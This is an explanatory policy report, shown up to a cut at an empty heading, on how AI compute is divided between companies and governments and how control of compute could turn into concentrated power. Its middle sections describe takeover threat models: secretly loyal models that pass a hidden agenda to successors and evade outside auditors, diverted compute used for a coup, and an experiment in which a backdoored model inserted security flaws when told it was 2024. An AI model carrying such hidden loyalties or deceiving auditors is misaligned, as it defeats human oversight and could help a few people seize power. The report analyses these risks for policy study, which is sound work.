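# Dividing computing power between public and private hands as a safeguard against concentrated AI power

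## What compute is and who holds it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence, and the word also covers the chips and data centres that supply it. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, and a handful of American companies own most of the world's stock. Some writers on AI policy worry that a group with so much compute might gain economic or political control that the rest of society could no longer check, which they call power concentration. One remedy they propose is for the public to hold a share of the compute, perhaps a large one. Others fear this remedy more than the problem, because compute held by a government can concentrate power in the government. Much of the dispute depends on what it means to hold compute and on who holds how much today.

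### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images on screens. Nvidia is their main supplier. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by their dedicated circuits for this kind of multiplication, fast memory, and support for the short, imprecise numbers that are sufficient for AI training.

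A large model needs thousands of these chips working as one machine. Chips joined by fast networking form a cluster, and a data centre is the building around it, with its power supply and cooling. The largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues recorded as of March 2025 was Colossus, which the company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, its hardware was worth about $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households use. The leading machine of 2019, the US government's Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts.

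Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by processing a huge amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model for tasks such as answering a question or writing a program. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but people request billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that most AI compute went to inference, based on figures that large technology companies had given some years earlier. Google had put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud division had put it at 90% of its workload.

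A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, may split its compute differently. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Largely the same chips can do both kinds of work. Sastry and colleagues guessed that one copy of a large model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, so the owner of a cluster like Colossus could train a new model or run several thousand copies of an old one.

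### Counting capacity

The basic measure of computing capacity is operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about a million billion (10¹⁵) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. By July 2024, H100s supplied more than half the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data.

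To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The usual method is the one used in *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed instead.

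The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it is based on the manufacturer's figure for peak speed, while real work also depends on memory, networking and the efficiency of the owner's software. Totals can also change a lot depending on whether speed is measured with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues counted 110,000 H100-equivalents in China using 8-bit speed. Dividing the same machines' 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 190,000, presumably because many chips there have no 8-bit mode and so count for half as much in the 8-bit total. The American total rises only from 850,000 to about 920,000. Comparisons between owners with similar chips are therefore safer than comparisons between countries.

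### Four ways to hold compute

A company or government can hold compute by owning it, renting it, deciding who uses it, or having the legal power to seize it or switch it off. Different parties often fill these roles for the same building.

Ownership means legal title to the chips. Epoch assigns it by informal judgement, because outside investors or a data centre's developer often own part of what is listed under one company's name, as with Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first cluster. A company may also own a cluster outright and pledge it as security for its debts.

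Renting gives a customer the right to run computations on somebody else's chips. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Several companies can stand between the owner and the user. Epoch AI's cluster records describe a plan for a very large site in Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle leases the cluster, Microsoft leases it from Oracle, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft. Rental arrangements can also change quickly without any change in who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of the first Colossus and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year.

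Deciding who uses the chips is a separate power. Google gives about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and divides the rest between its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising. A laboratory inside a rich company can therefore be short of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes of DeepMind. Whoever possesses the chips usually decides who uses them. Sastry and colleagues observed that the possessor of a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. A tenant's protection against this is its contract. But a contract or a condition of funding can also give the power to a public body that owns no chips. Epoch's records include a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa, cut off from the internet, whose users are American intelligence agencies.

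Governments also have legal power over compute they don't own. They can forbid a sale, demand information, or order a data centre on their territory to close. The United States has used the first two of these powers. In October 2022 it prohibited the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. A year later, an executive order by President Biden required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. American companies also build data centres abroad, where both the host government and the US government have some legal power over them.

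"Public compute" usually refers to capacity that a public body owns, funds or has the right to allocate. Legal power over private compute does not count, because every government has some such power over every data centre in its territory, and counting it would make nearly all compute public.

### Why chips attract regulators

Governments took an interest in chips partly because chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. The standard account is a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, which names four properties that make compute governable.

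The 2024 paper "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties, and only compute rates high on all of them. Compute is detectable, because a big AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs large-scale power and cooling. It is excludable, because a chip that one person is using cannot do the same work for somebody else, and its possessor can refuse access. Published algorithms are much harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed, because anyone with the RSA paper could copy it. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and read their specifications, while nobody has a good way to measure research talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper was published, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority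 of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. The paper also warns that controls on compute could themselves centralise power.

Later evidence supports the list with some qualifications. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate for all of Nvidia's official sales there since 2022 is 400,000. Large numbers of chips therefore got past the controls, and the wide range shows how little outsiders can see of the smuggling. Servers moving through a reseller are much harder to find than a data centre, which is easy to spot from the air. Nvidia's dominance of chip design has also weakened. Google's TPUs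 now amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total.

### Public, private and mixed ownership

The best-known figures on how computing power is divided between public and private owners come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled with Epoch AI. They searched news reports, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers for clusters with at least 1% of the performance of the leading cluster at the time. They classified clusters owned by governments or universities as public and those owned by companies as private. A third category, public/private, covers clusters with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

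Epoch's calculation uses the 427 clusters with a known sector, start date and 16-bit speed. For each day, it adds up the speed of every cluster that had started by then and divides each sector's total by the whole. The private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in May 2025. Of the other 20%, 9% was public and 11% mixed, though people often describe all of it as public. To gauge the uncertainty, Epoch redrew its list of clusters at random a thousand times and recalculated, which gave 90% ranges of 5 to 16% for public, 5 to 18% for mixed and 69 to 87% for private. Pilz and colleagues, with slightly different filters and a cut-off two months earlier, put the public share at about 15%, which is inside Epoch's range.

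These ranges don't account for the largest source of error, which is the dataset's limited and uneven coverage. It covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute, including 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's cloud capacity, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and nothing from Apple. Governments publicise their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the true public share is probably lower than the measured one. In the extreme case where the dataset contained every public cluster in the world and 15% of all compute, a measured public share of 9% would mean a true share of 1.4%. Nobody thinks the coverage of public clusters is that complete, but 9% seems closer to an upper bound than a central estimate. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, and Pilz and colleagues call the shift large and robust across the whole dataset.

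Between 2019 and 2025, the total capacity of private clusters in Epoch's data grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public clusters 1.8-fold, so the ratio of public to private capacity fell by a third each year (1.8/2.7 = 2/3). If the public starts with 20% of capacity and companies with 80%, and these rates continue, the public share falls to 14% after one year, 10% after two and 7% after three. The 20% figure favors the public side because it counts every mixed public-private cluster as public. Without the mixed clusters, the split is 9 parts public to 80 private, and the public share falls from 10% to about 3% in three years.

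| | Public share at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed clusters counted as public | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Mixed clusters left out | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The growth rates of public and private capacity fit the shares recorded in 2019 and 2025. In 2019 the public share was about 60%, a ratio of public to private capacity of 1.5 to 1. If that ratio shrinks by a third each year, the public share falls to about 10% over the roughly six and a third years from the start of 2019 to May 2025. The 20% often quoted for 2025 is higher because it includes mixed clusters, while the growth rates cover only wholly public and wholly private ones. Without the mixed clusters, the public share in 2025 is 9 parts in 89, which is also about 10%. The 2019 shares left almost no room for mixed clusters, so that category grew faster than either of the others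 to reach 11%. It may keep growing, since Epoch's records of planned sites class the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a one-gigawatt campus in France as mixed.

Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.9-fold a year for the public sector. These rates do not measure growth in each sector's total computing power, and they also exclude mixed ownership. The public sector had fallen behind by this measure too. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

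### The hyperscalers' share

Epoch AI's newer ownership data starts with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have made or sold, and assigns them to owners using company accounts and analysts' estimates. This avoids the patchy coverage of a search for individual clusters, but it requires some judgement about who bought what. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese customers together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

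This data has no category for public owners, so it cannot update the 2025 split, but it does limit how large the public share outside China could be. After the hyperscalers' 71%, the Chinese 5%, about 4% for CoreWeave (a company that rents out AI chips) and about 3% for xAI, some 17% of the world's compute remains. That remainder includes every public machine outside China, as well as the chips of dozens of smaller cloud companies and most of the smuggled chips. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but Epoch describes this as a marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States champion and corporations mostly own.

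### The frontier developers' share

The use of compute is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch's September 2026 estimates for the five developers with the most compute are below. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
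| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of working capacity. In May, using rougher figures, Epoch had judged that the share was probably under half. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

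That share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and theirs keeps growing a third faster than the total, they will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is more an illustration of compound growth than a forecast, since the chip industry may be unable to keep up. Because both companies mostly rent their compute, such growth would concentrate control over its use while leaving its ownership much the same.

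### Capital spending in 2026

Spending figures are more recent than any count of chips. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level. Company guidance collected at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals $720–740 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and gives a total of as much as $828 billion.

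Not all of this spending goes to AI chips. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and every company's includes land and buildings. Even so, the gap with public budgets is large. The most expensive government machines in Pilz and colleagues' data, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend that much in a little over six hours.

Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres across all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The hyperscalers already spend most of their operating profits on this investment, and Epoch says its rapid growth may not continue after this year. If growth slowed, the existing chips would stay with their present owners, and even flat spending would keep adding to the stock for years.

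## How control of compute becomes power

A company that owns chips can grow rich by selling computing time, as others do by selling oil or steel, but this gives it no authority over anyone. The particular worry about compute is that as AI becomes able to do more of the work that people do, whoever controls the chips will control a workforce. Some writers think that a small group with a large enough AI workforce could seize control of a state. Others expect firms and governments to gradually come to depend on a few suppliers and find it harder to refuse them.

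### From chips to workers

Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Suppose one AI clerk needs two chips. A ministry with 1,000 chips can run 500 clerks, and a company with 10,000 chips can run 5,000. If engineers find a way to run a clerk on one chip, both workforces double, and the company still has ten times as many clerks as the ministry. As long as both run equally good models, the ratio between their workforces equals the ratio between their chip counts, however many chips each worker needs.

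The actual number of workers is much harder to estimate. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a rough estimate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They put the company's inference capacity at about 480,000 H100-equivalents. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token from GPT-5 took an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations. With those figures, OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, came to about 20 trillion. They used 19 trillion as their middle value.

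Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers requires an estimate of how many tokens make up a day's work. One estimate is based on the speed of human thought, and the other on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which GPT-5 did software tasks that take a person about an hour.

| Basis for one day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Workers, at 19 trillion tokens a day |
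|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute, for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5's tokens on an hour-long task, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Combining the two gave an estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also describes as poorly measured. An older method, which divides a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

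The middle estimate works out to roughly 15 workers per H100-equivalent. OpenAI used half of its compute for inference, which at that ratio would have given it about 13 million workers by the end of 2025. But the count covers only tasks that the AI of the time could already do, and running more copies would not have helped with the rest.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what would happen if that limit disappeared. They use a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, and estimates that the brain's computing power is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, that company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American employee works. For comparison, about 20 million people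 work full time in research and development worldwide. Davidson and his co-authors favour the upper end of that range of copies, partly because they expect AI to find ways to run on less computing power.

### The people a ruler needs

A large workforce matters politically because rulers have always needed other people's help. Even a dictator cannot collect taxes or guard prisons alone, and the people who do this work can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often declined to join coups. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* describes how military rulers in Ghana gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with them and the country could not function without society's cooperation.

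Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check. A ruler with enough obedient AI workers could replace officials who resign and employees who strike. The ruler could also replace his or her own supporters, so they would lose their influence too.

For this to happen, AI would have to do the physical work of the state as well as its paperwork. Compute alone might replace a tax inspector or a censor, but replacing a soldier also requires building a robot, so the argument is stronger for office staff than for armies. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though they note that much technical progress would have to come first.

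Employers already have a commercial reason to replace office staff with AI. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Replacing staff would leave managers with fewer people who could refuse an order, even if nobody in the company wanted political power.

A plotter would not need AI to replace every soldier. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because the rest of the army did not step in. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson suggested that a coup might succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A small AI force could therefore be enough, but only after an army had handed much of its work to machines.

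### Three routes to seizing power

Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. His report with Finnveden and Hadshar concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. It describes three ways such AI could help a few people take over a country, and compute plays a different part in each.

In one route, the leaders of an institution fill it with AI that openly obeys them. The report imagines a developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask that the AI also have ethical limits, but managers reject these as bad for productivity. The company's chief can then give unethical orders that a human team might have resisted. This route needs enough compute to run the replacements, but authority matters more than chips, so it suits government officials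 at least as well as company bosses.

In another scenario, a chief executive has AI systems build the next model so that it appears to serve its users but secretly serves the chief executive. That model helps to build its successors and passes on this hidden loyalty, until an army buys a system descended from it. Training compute matters most here, because whoever controls the training runs can shape the models' goals. A large advantage in compute also helps to conceal the loyalty, because outside auditors whose own AI is much weaker may be unable to find what the developer's AI has hidden.

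Researchers have built crude versions of a hidden agenda. In an Anthropic experiment that Davidson discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson thought that thorough testing would probably expose an agenda in the models of that time. A loyalty useful for a coup would have to be far more flexible, and it would have to go undetected even by tests invented years later and run on a stored copy of the model. Armies also use hundreds of specialised systems, and human reviewers or other companies' AI might notice a flaw in one of them. There is no good evidence yet on whether a plotter could overcome these obstacles.

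Compute matters most directly in the remaining route, exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military computers or design weapons. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he expected the compute used to train an advanced model could run hundreds of millions of copies of it, so an executive who secretly diverted 1% would have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting. On the 2025 estimate for OpenAI, 1% comes to 70,000 digital workers (range 4,000 to 3 million), who could help only with tasks that AI could do in 2025.

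Extra compute can also make a single AI more capable, because many models get better answers when they work on a problem for longer. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 20% on a difficult mathematics exam with little computing time and about 80% with a lot. The people who allocate a company's compute may therefore get better advice than everyone else, even from a model the public can use. They also get new models first. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it in April 2025.

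### Whether the leader pulls away

Exclusive access is dangerous only if the leading developer is well ahead. A lead of a few months has not usually given a company much of an advantage, but Davidson and colleagues think that automated AI research could change this. A developer whose AI can do all of its research could use a huge AI workforce to improve the next model, which would do research even faster. Davidson thinks there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce as much progress in the first four months of full automation as three years at recent rates, which is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, a rival four months behind would be three years behind in ability, and the leader could get further ahead by also buying more chips.

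The 40% is Davidson's forecast, and there is no past case of fully automated research to test it against. *Counting AGIs* compares numbers of researchers instead. Thousands to tens of thousands of people have driven recent AI progress, so a larger number of human-level AI researchers should speed it up substantially, unless development plateaus near the human level. This argument depends on the AI researchers being human-level. Seven million digital workers would have outnumbered human AI researchers hundreds of times over in 2025, so the limited range of work each copy could do held AI research back more than the number of copies did.

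There is also evidence that followers catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. A poorer developer can therefore often match the leader's abilities a year or two later. The number of groups training the most expensive models also grew, from four in the two decades to 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues still expect concentration, because a frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer, which favours a single large supplier, and because a government might merge rival projects for security reasons. If research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks it might, a lag of a year or two will also leave followers much further behind than it used to.

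On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would develop superhuman AI and that their executives would use it to gain some extra influence. He was more doubtful that one of them would decide to do something as extreme as creating a hidden loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He gave each of these two steps perhaps a 40% chance, or 16% for both, and settled on a figure roughly near that. He then wondered whether it should be higher, because a head of state might also attempt a coup. He set no time limit, and putting the two steps at 10% each would give 1%.

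History is only a loose guide here. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its home country. He suggested this was because weapons need soldiers, whom the army trains, and because armies buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would leave armies without alternative suppliers.

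### Prices, taxes and the need for workers

Companies could also gain power without breaking any law. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which AI companies come to dominate the economy. It starts with the hold-up problem, in which a buyer who has reorganised a business around one supplier can no longer leave, so the supplier can raise the price.

A firm that pays its accounts staff $12 million a year might replace them with AI for $2 million. If the AI had cost $10 million from the start, the switch would hardly have been worth the trouble. Once the staff have gone, though, the supplier could charge almost $12 million, plus something for the cost of hiring and training new people, before the firm would gain by returning to human staff. Competition between suppliers would prevent this, but Carvalho fears that competition may fail if only a few companies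 have leading models and a government that wants to win a race with China exempts them from antitrust law.

Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay more to rent xAI's chips than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and the rent may include a large premium. This shows that chip owners can charge a lot when chips are scarce. It is not evidence of hold-up, because the buyers were expanding and chose to sign.

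An AI supplier could exert more pressure by refusing to sell than by charging a high price. Carvalho compares such a refusal to a strike. If a country's offices and factories run on foreign AI, the supplier can stop their work much as a union can, and might use the threat to win a change of policy. A supplier could also quietly give a disfavoured customer worse service, which the customer would struggle to prove.

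Carvalho expects AI companies to turn money into political influence through lobbying, donations and the media, as rich industries have done before. He adds that taxation could give them further influence. If AI displaces many workers, governments will collect less income tax just as more people need support, so they will have to raise more from the AI companies, which can then bargain over how the money is spent. Davidson and colleagues draw a parallel with oil states, whose governments are often less accountable because oil revenue makes them less dependent on their citizens' taxes.

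Carvalho's most far-reaching argument is that automation could end the bargain between classes. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because they feared unrest and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. If machines do the work, elites lose these reasons to support schools, hospitals and votes for everyone else. This would be true with one AI company or fifty, so competition between suppliers would not solve the problem. But the argument assumes that AI and robots will replace nearly all human labour and that elites share power only for selfish reasons.

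Carvalho supports these claims with economic theory and historical comparison, but offers no measurements of AI companies' prices or lobbying. He also considers the possibility that advanced AI becomes cheap. If small organisations can run the best AI on their own machines, no supplier can threaten to cut them off. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, having reportedly trained its predecessor for $5.58 million. By May 2026 Epoch AI described such downloadable models as "not too far behind" the leaders. Carvalho replies that a model that is cheap to train may still need a lot of compute to run, and that companies selling applications might become the new giants, as Google and Facebook did on an internet that others had built.

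### When the customer is a government

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows what can happen when a state depends on an AI supplier. The department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The defence secretary proposed applying the Defense Production Act to Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. A few days later, in March 2026, the department declared it a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and that the decision endangered a $200 million contract.

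The courts have not settled the matter. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges nevertheless thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In late August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. A week later a senior official said the designation still stood, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic's separate case in Washington was still pending at that point.

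For a time, a private company set limits on what the world's most powerful military could do with its product. A tank maker could hardly do that after delivery. The Pentagon also had trouble checking what it had bought, so it had to trust the supplier or find another one. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the department's lawyers told the court AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

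But the government retaliated almost six months before Anthropic won its ruling in California. Anthropic also rents nearly all its compute, so its bargaining power came from a model the department wanted. The case is therefore good evidence that governments can come to depend on AI suppliers, but weaker evidence that owning chips creates that dependence.

### Deciding what gets studied

The best-documented effect of unequal compute is on research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences. In 2012, a program trained on graphics chips won a well-known image-recognition contest, and AI researchers quickly turned to its method, deep learning, which needs far more compute than earlier methods. Because few people had expected this change, Ahmed and Wahed could use conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers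 each group would have published at AI conferences if it had never happened.

| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence "in part" to unequal access to compute, which they call the "compute divide". An analysis of the papers' wording supported this explanation, since the big firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Other causes probably contributed. The firms also had large private datasets, and big companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The difference in hardware has since grown, because companies have added capacity faster than governments and universities.

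Influence over research is a milder form of power than a coup, but it affects the other routes to power. Companies tend to study what they can sell, so questions with no commercial value may go unanswered. Outsiders with little compute are also less able to learn how the largest models behave, and a model's hidden loyalties would be hardest to find if only its developers could look for them.

### Rivals, landlords and the police

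One obstacle to a company seizing power today is that it has rivals with similar resources. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute. If the head of one company used its AI workers in a plot, another company would have about as many that could help expose it. Davidson told AXRP that even two independent developers would reduce the danger a good deal, because each could examine the other's models. A hidden loyalty in one company's AI would be no reason to expect the same loyalty in the other's.

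Rivalry between AI developers protects against concentrated power only while they remain closely matched. Automated research might let one pull ahead, and so might ordinary business deals. The lease between xAI and Anthropic, for example, gave one frontier developer the use of another's chips without a merger. Rivalry also does little to protect people if the economy no longer needs human workers.

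Leasing divides control further. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several cloud companies, any of which could cut them off. Much of their compute also serves paying customers, who would notice if it disappeared, so a developer could not easily turn all its chips to a secret purpose. Diverting 1% would be much easier to hide, though, and a cloud company must suspect something before it acts. Leasing also spreads power among only a few large companies, some of which are frontier developers themselves.

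The state is the strongest check on a company's power. Data centres stand on a government's territory, where police can enter them, and they need a steady supply of electricity. A company could not openly defy a government for long unless it already had its own armed force. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that first builds a vast industrial base of factories and robots, then converts it to making weapons when the government tries to break the company up. They consider a direct and secret military build-up by a chief executive riskier and less plausible. Even the industrial route requires years' worth of technical progress in a few months and a government that sees the factories being built but does not act.

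Governments may act too late to use their power over data centres. Antitrust cases often take many years, American law permits a monopoly that does not behave anti-competitively, and a rich company can delay new legislation. Officials also cannot respond to an AI's hidden loyalty until they find it, and a ministry that runs on a company's AI will hesitate to switch it off. The risk of acting too late depends mainly on how fast AI advances. Courts and parliaments have time to respond if AI advances over decades, but may not if it makes years of progress in months. At either speed, the state's power over data centres offers no protection when the people trying to take control are the officials who command the police.

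## The argument for a public share as large as the public share of spending

If control of compute can turn into power, society may want to hold some compute itself. One way to decide how much is the spending benchmark, which says the public share of compute should be about as large as the public sector's share of national spending. In the United States, that would be roughly 17% or 36%, depending on what counts as spending. Wholly public owners probably had less than 9% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

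The benchmark has no well-known published statement. It is a reconstruction from ideas that several writers on AI share, and it would be wrong to attribute it to any of them.

### Relative power and compute

The closest of these ideas appears in Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI. The essay defends six claims:

- Market forces alone will not make AI safe in time.
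- An automated AI scientist will not solve the problem either.
- AI should comply reasonably with written rules instead of acting on its own love of humanity.
- Detecting dangerous uses matters more than preventing them.
- Researchers can make AI safe without fully understanding its inner workings.
- Humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals.

Barak supports the last claim with the example of North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A state with such weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated today because other states are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile power can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. The same would be true of AI if many parties had it.

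Barak treats intelligence as measurable in units of compute, and sorts compute by whether it goes to attackers, defenders or ordinary business. Today the resources that societies spend on defence, policing and safety far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Barak thinks the present order could survive if defenders had a similar advantage in compute. Barak also hopes that compute, like money and weapons now, will mostly belong to bodies that answer at least somewhat to the public.

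That hope is close to the spending benchmark, but it includes no number and does not require governments to own anything. Barak's later essays don't give a number either. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak warns that "compute inequality could lead to an inequality in political power" and asks that oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens have strong AI models. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a company, a government or an AI.

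Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, also compare compute with money, calling it a "fundamental currency" of AI, but they are mainly concerned with who can build AI and who benefits from it. The essay *Rapid fire governance* proposes a numerical rule for a different purpose. Under it, the law would guarantee the US Congress as much total compute as the executive branch, so that legislators could oversee a government that runs on AI.

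### The argument step by step

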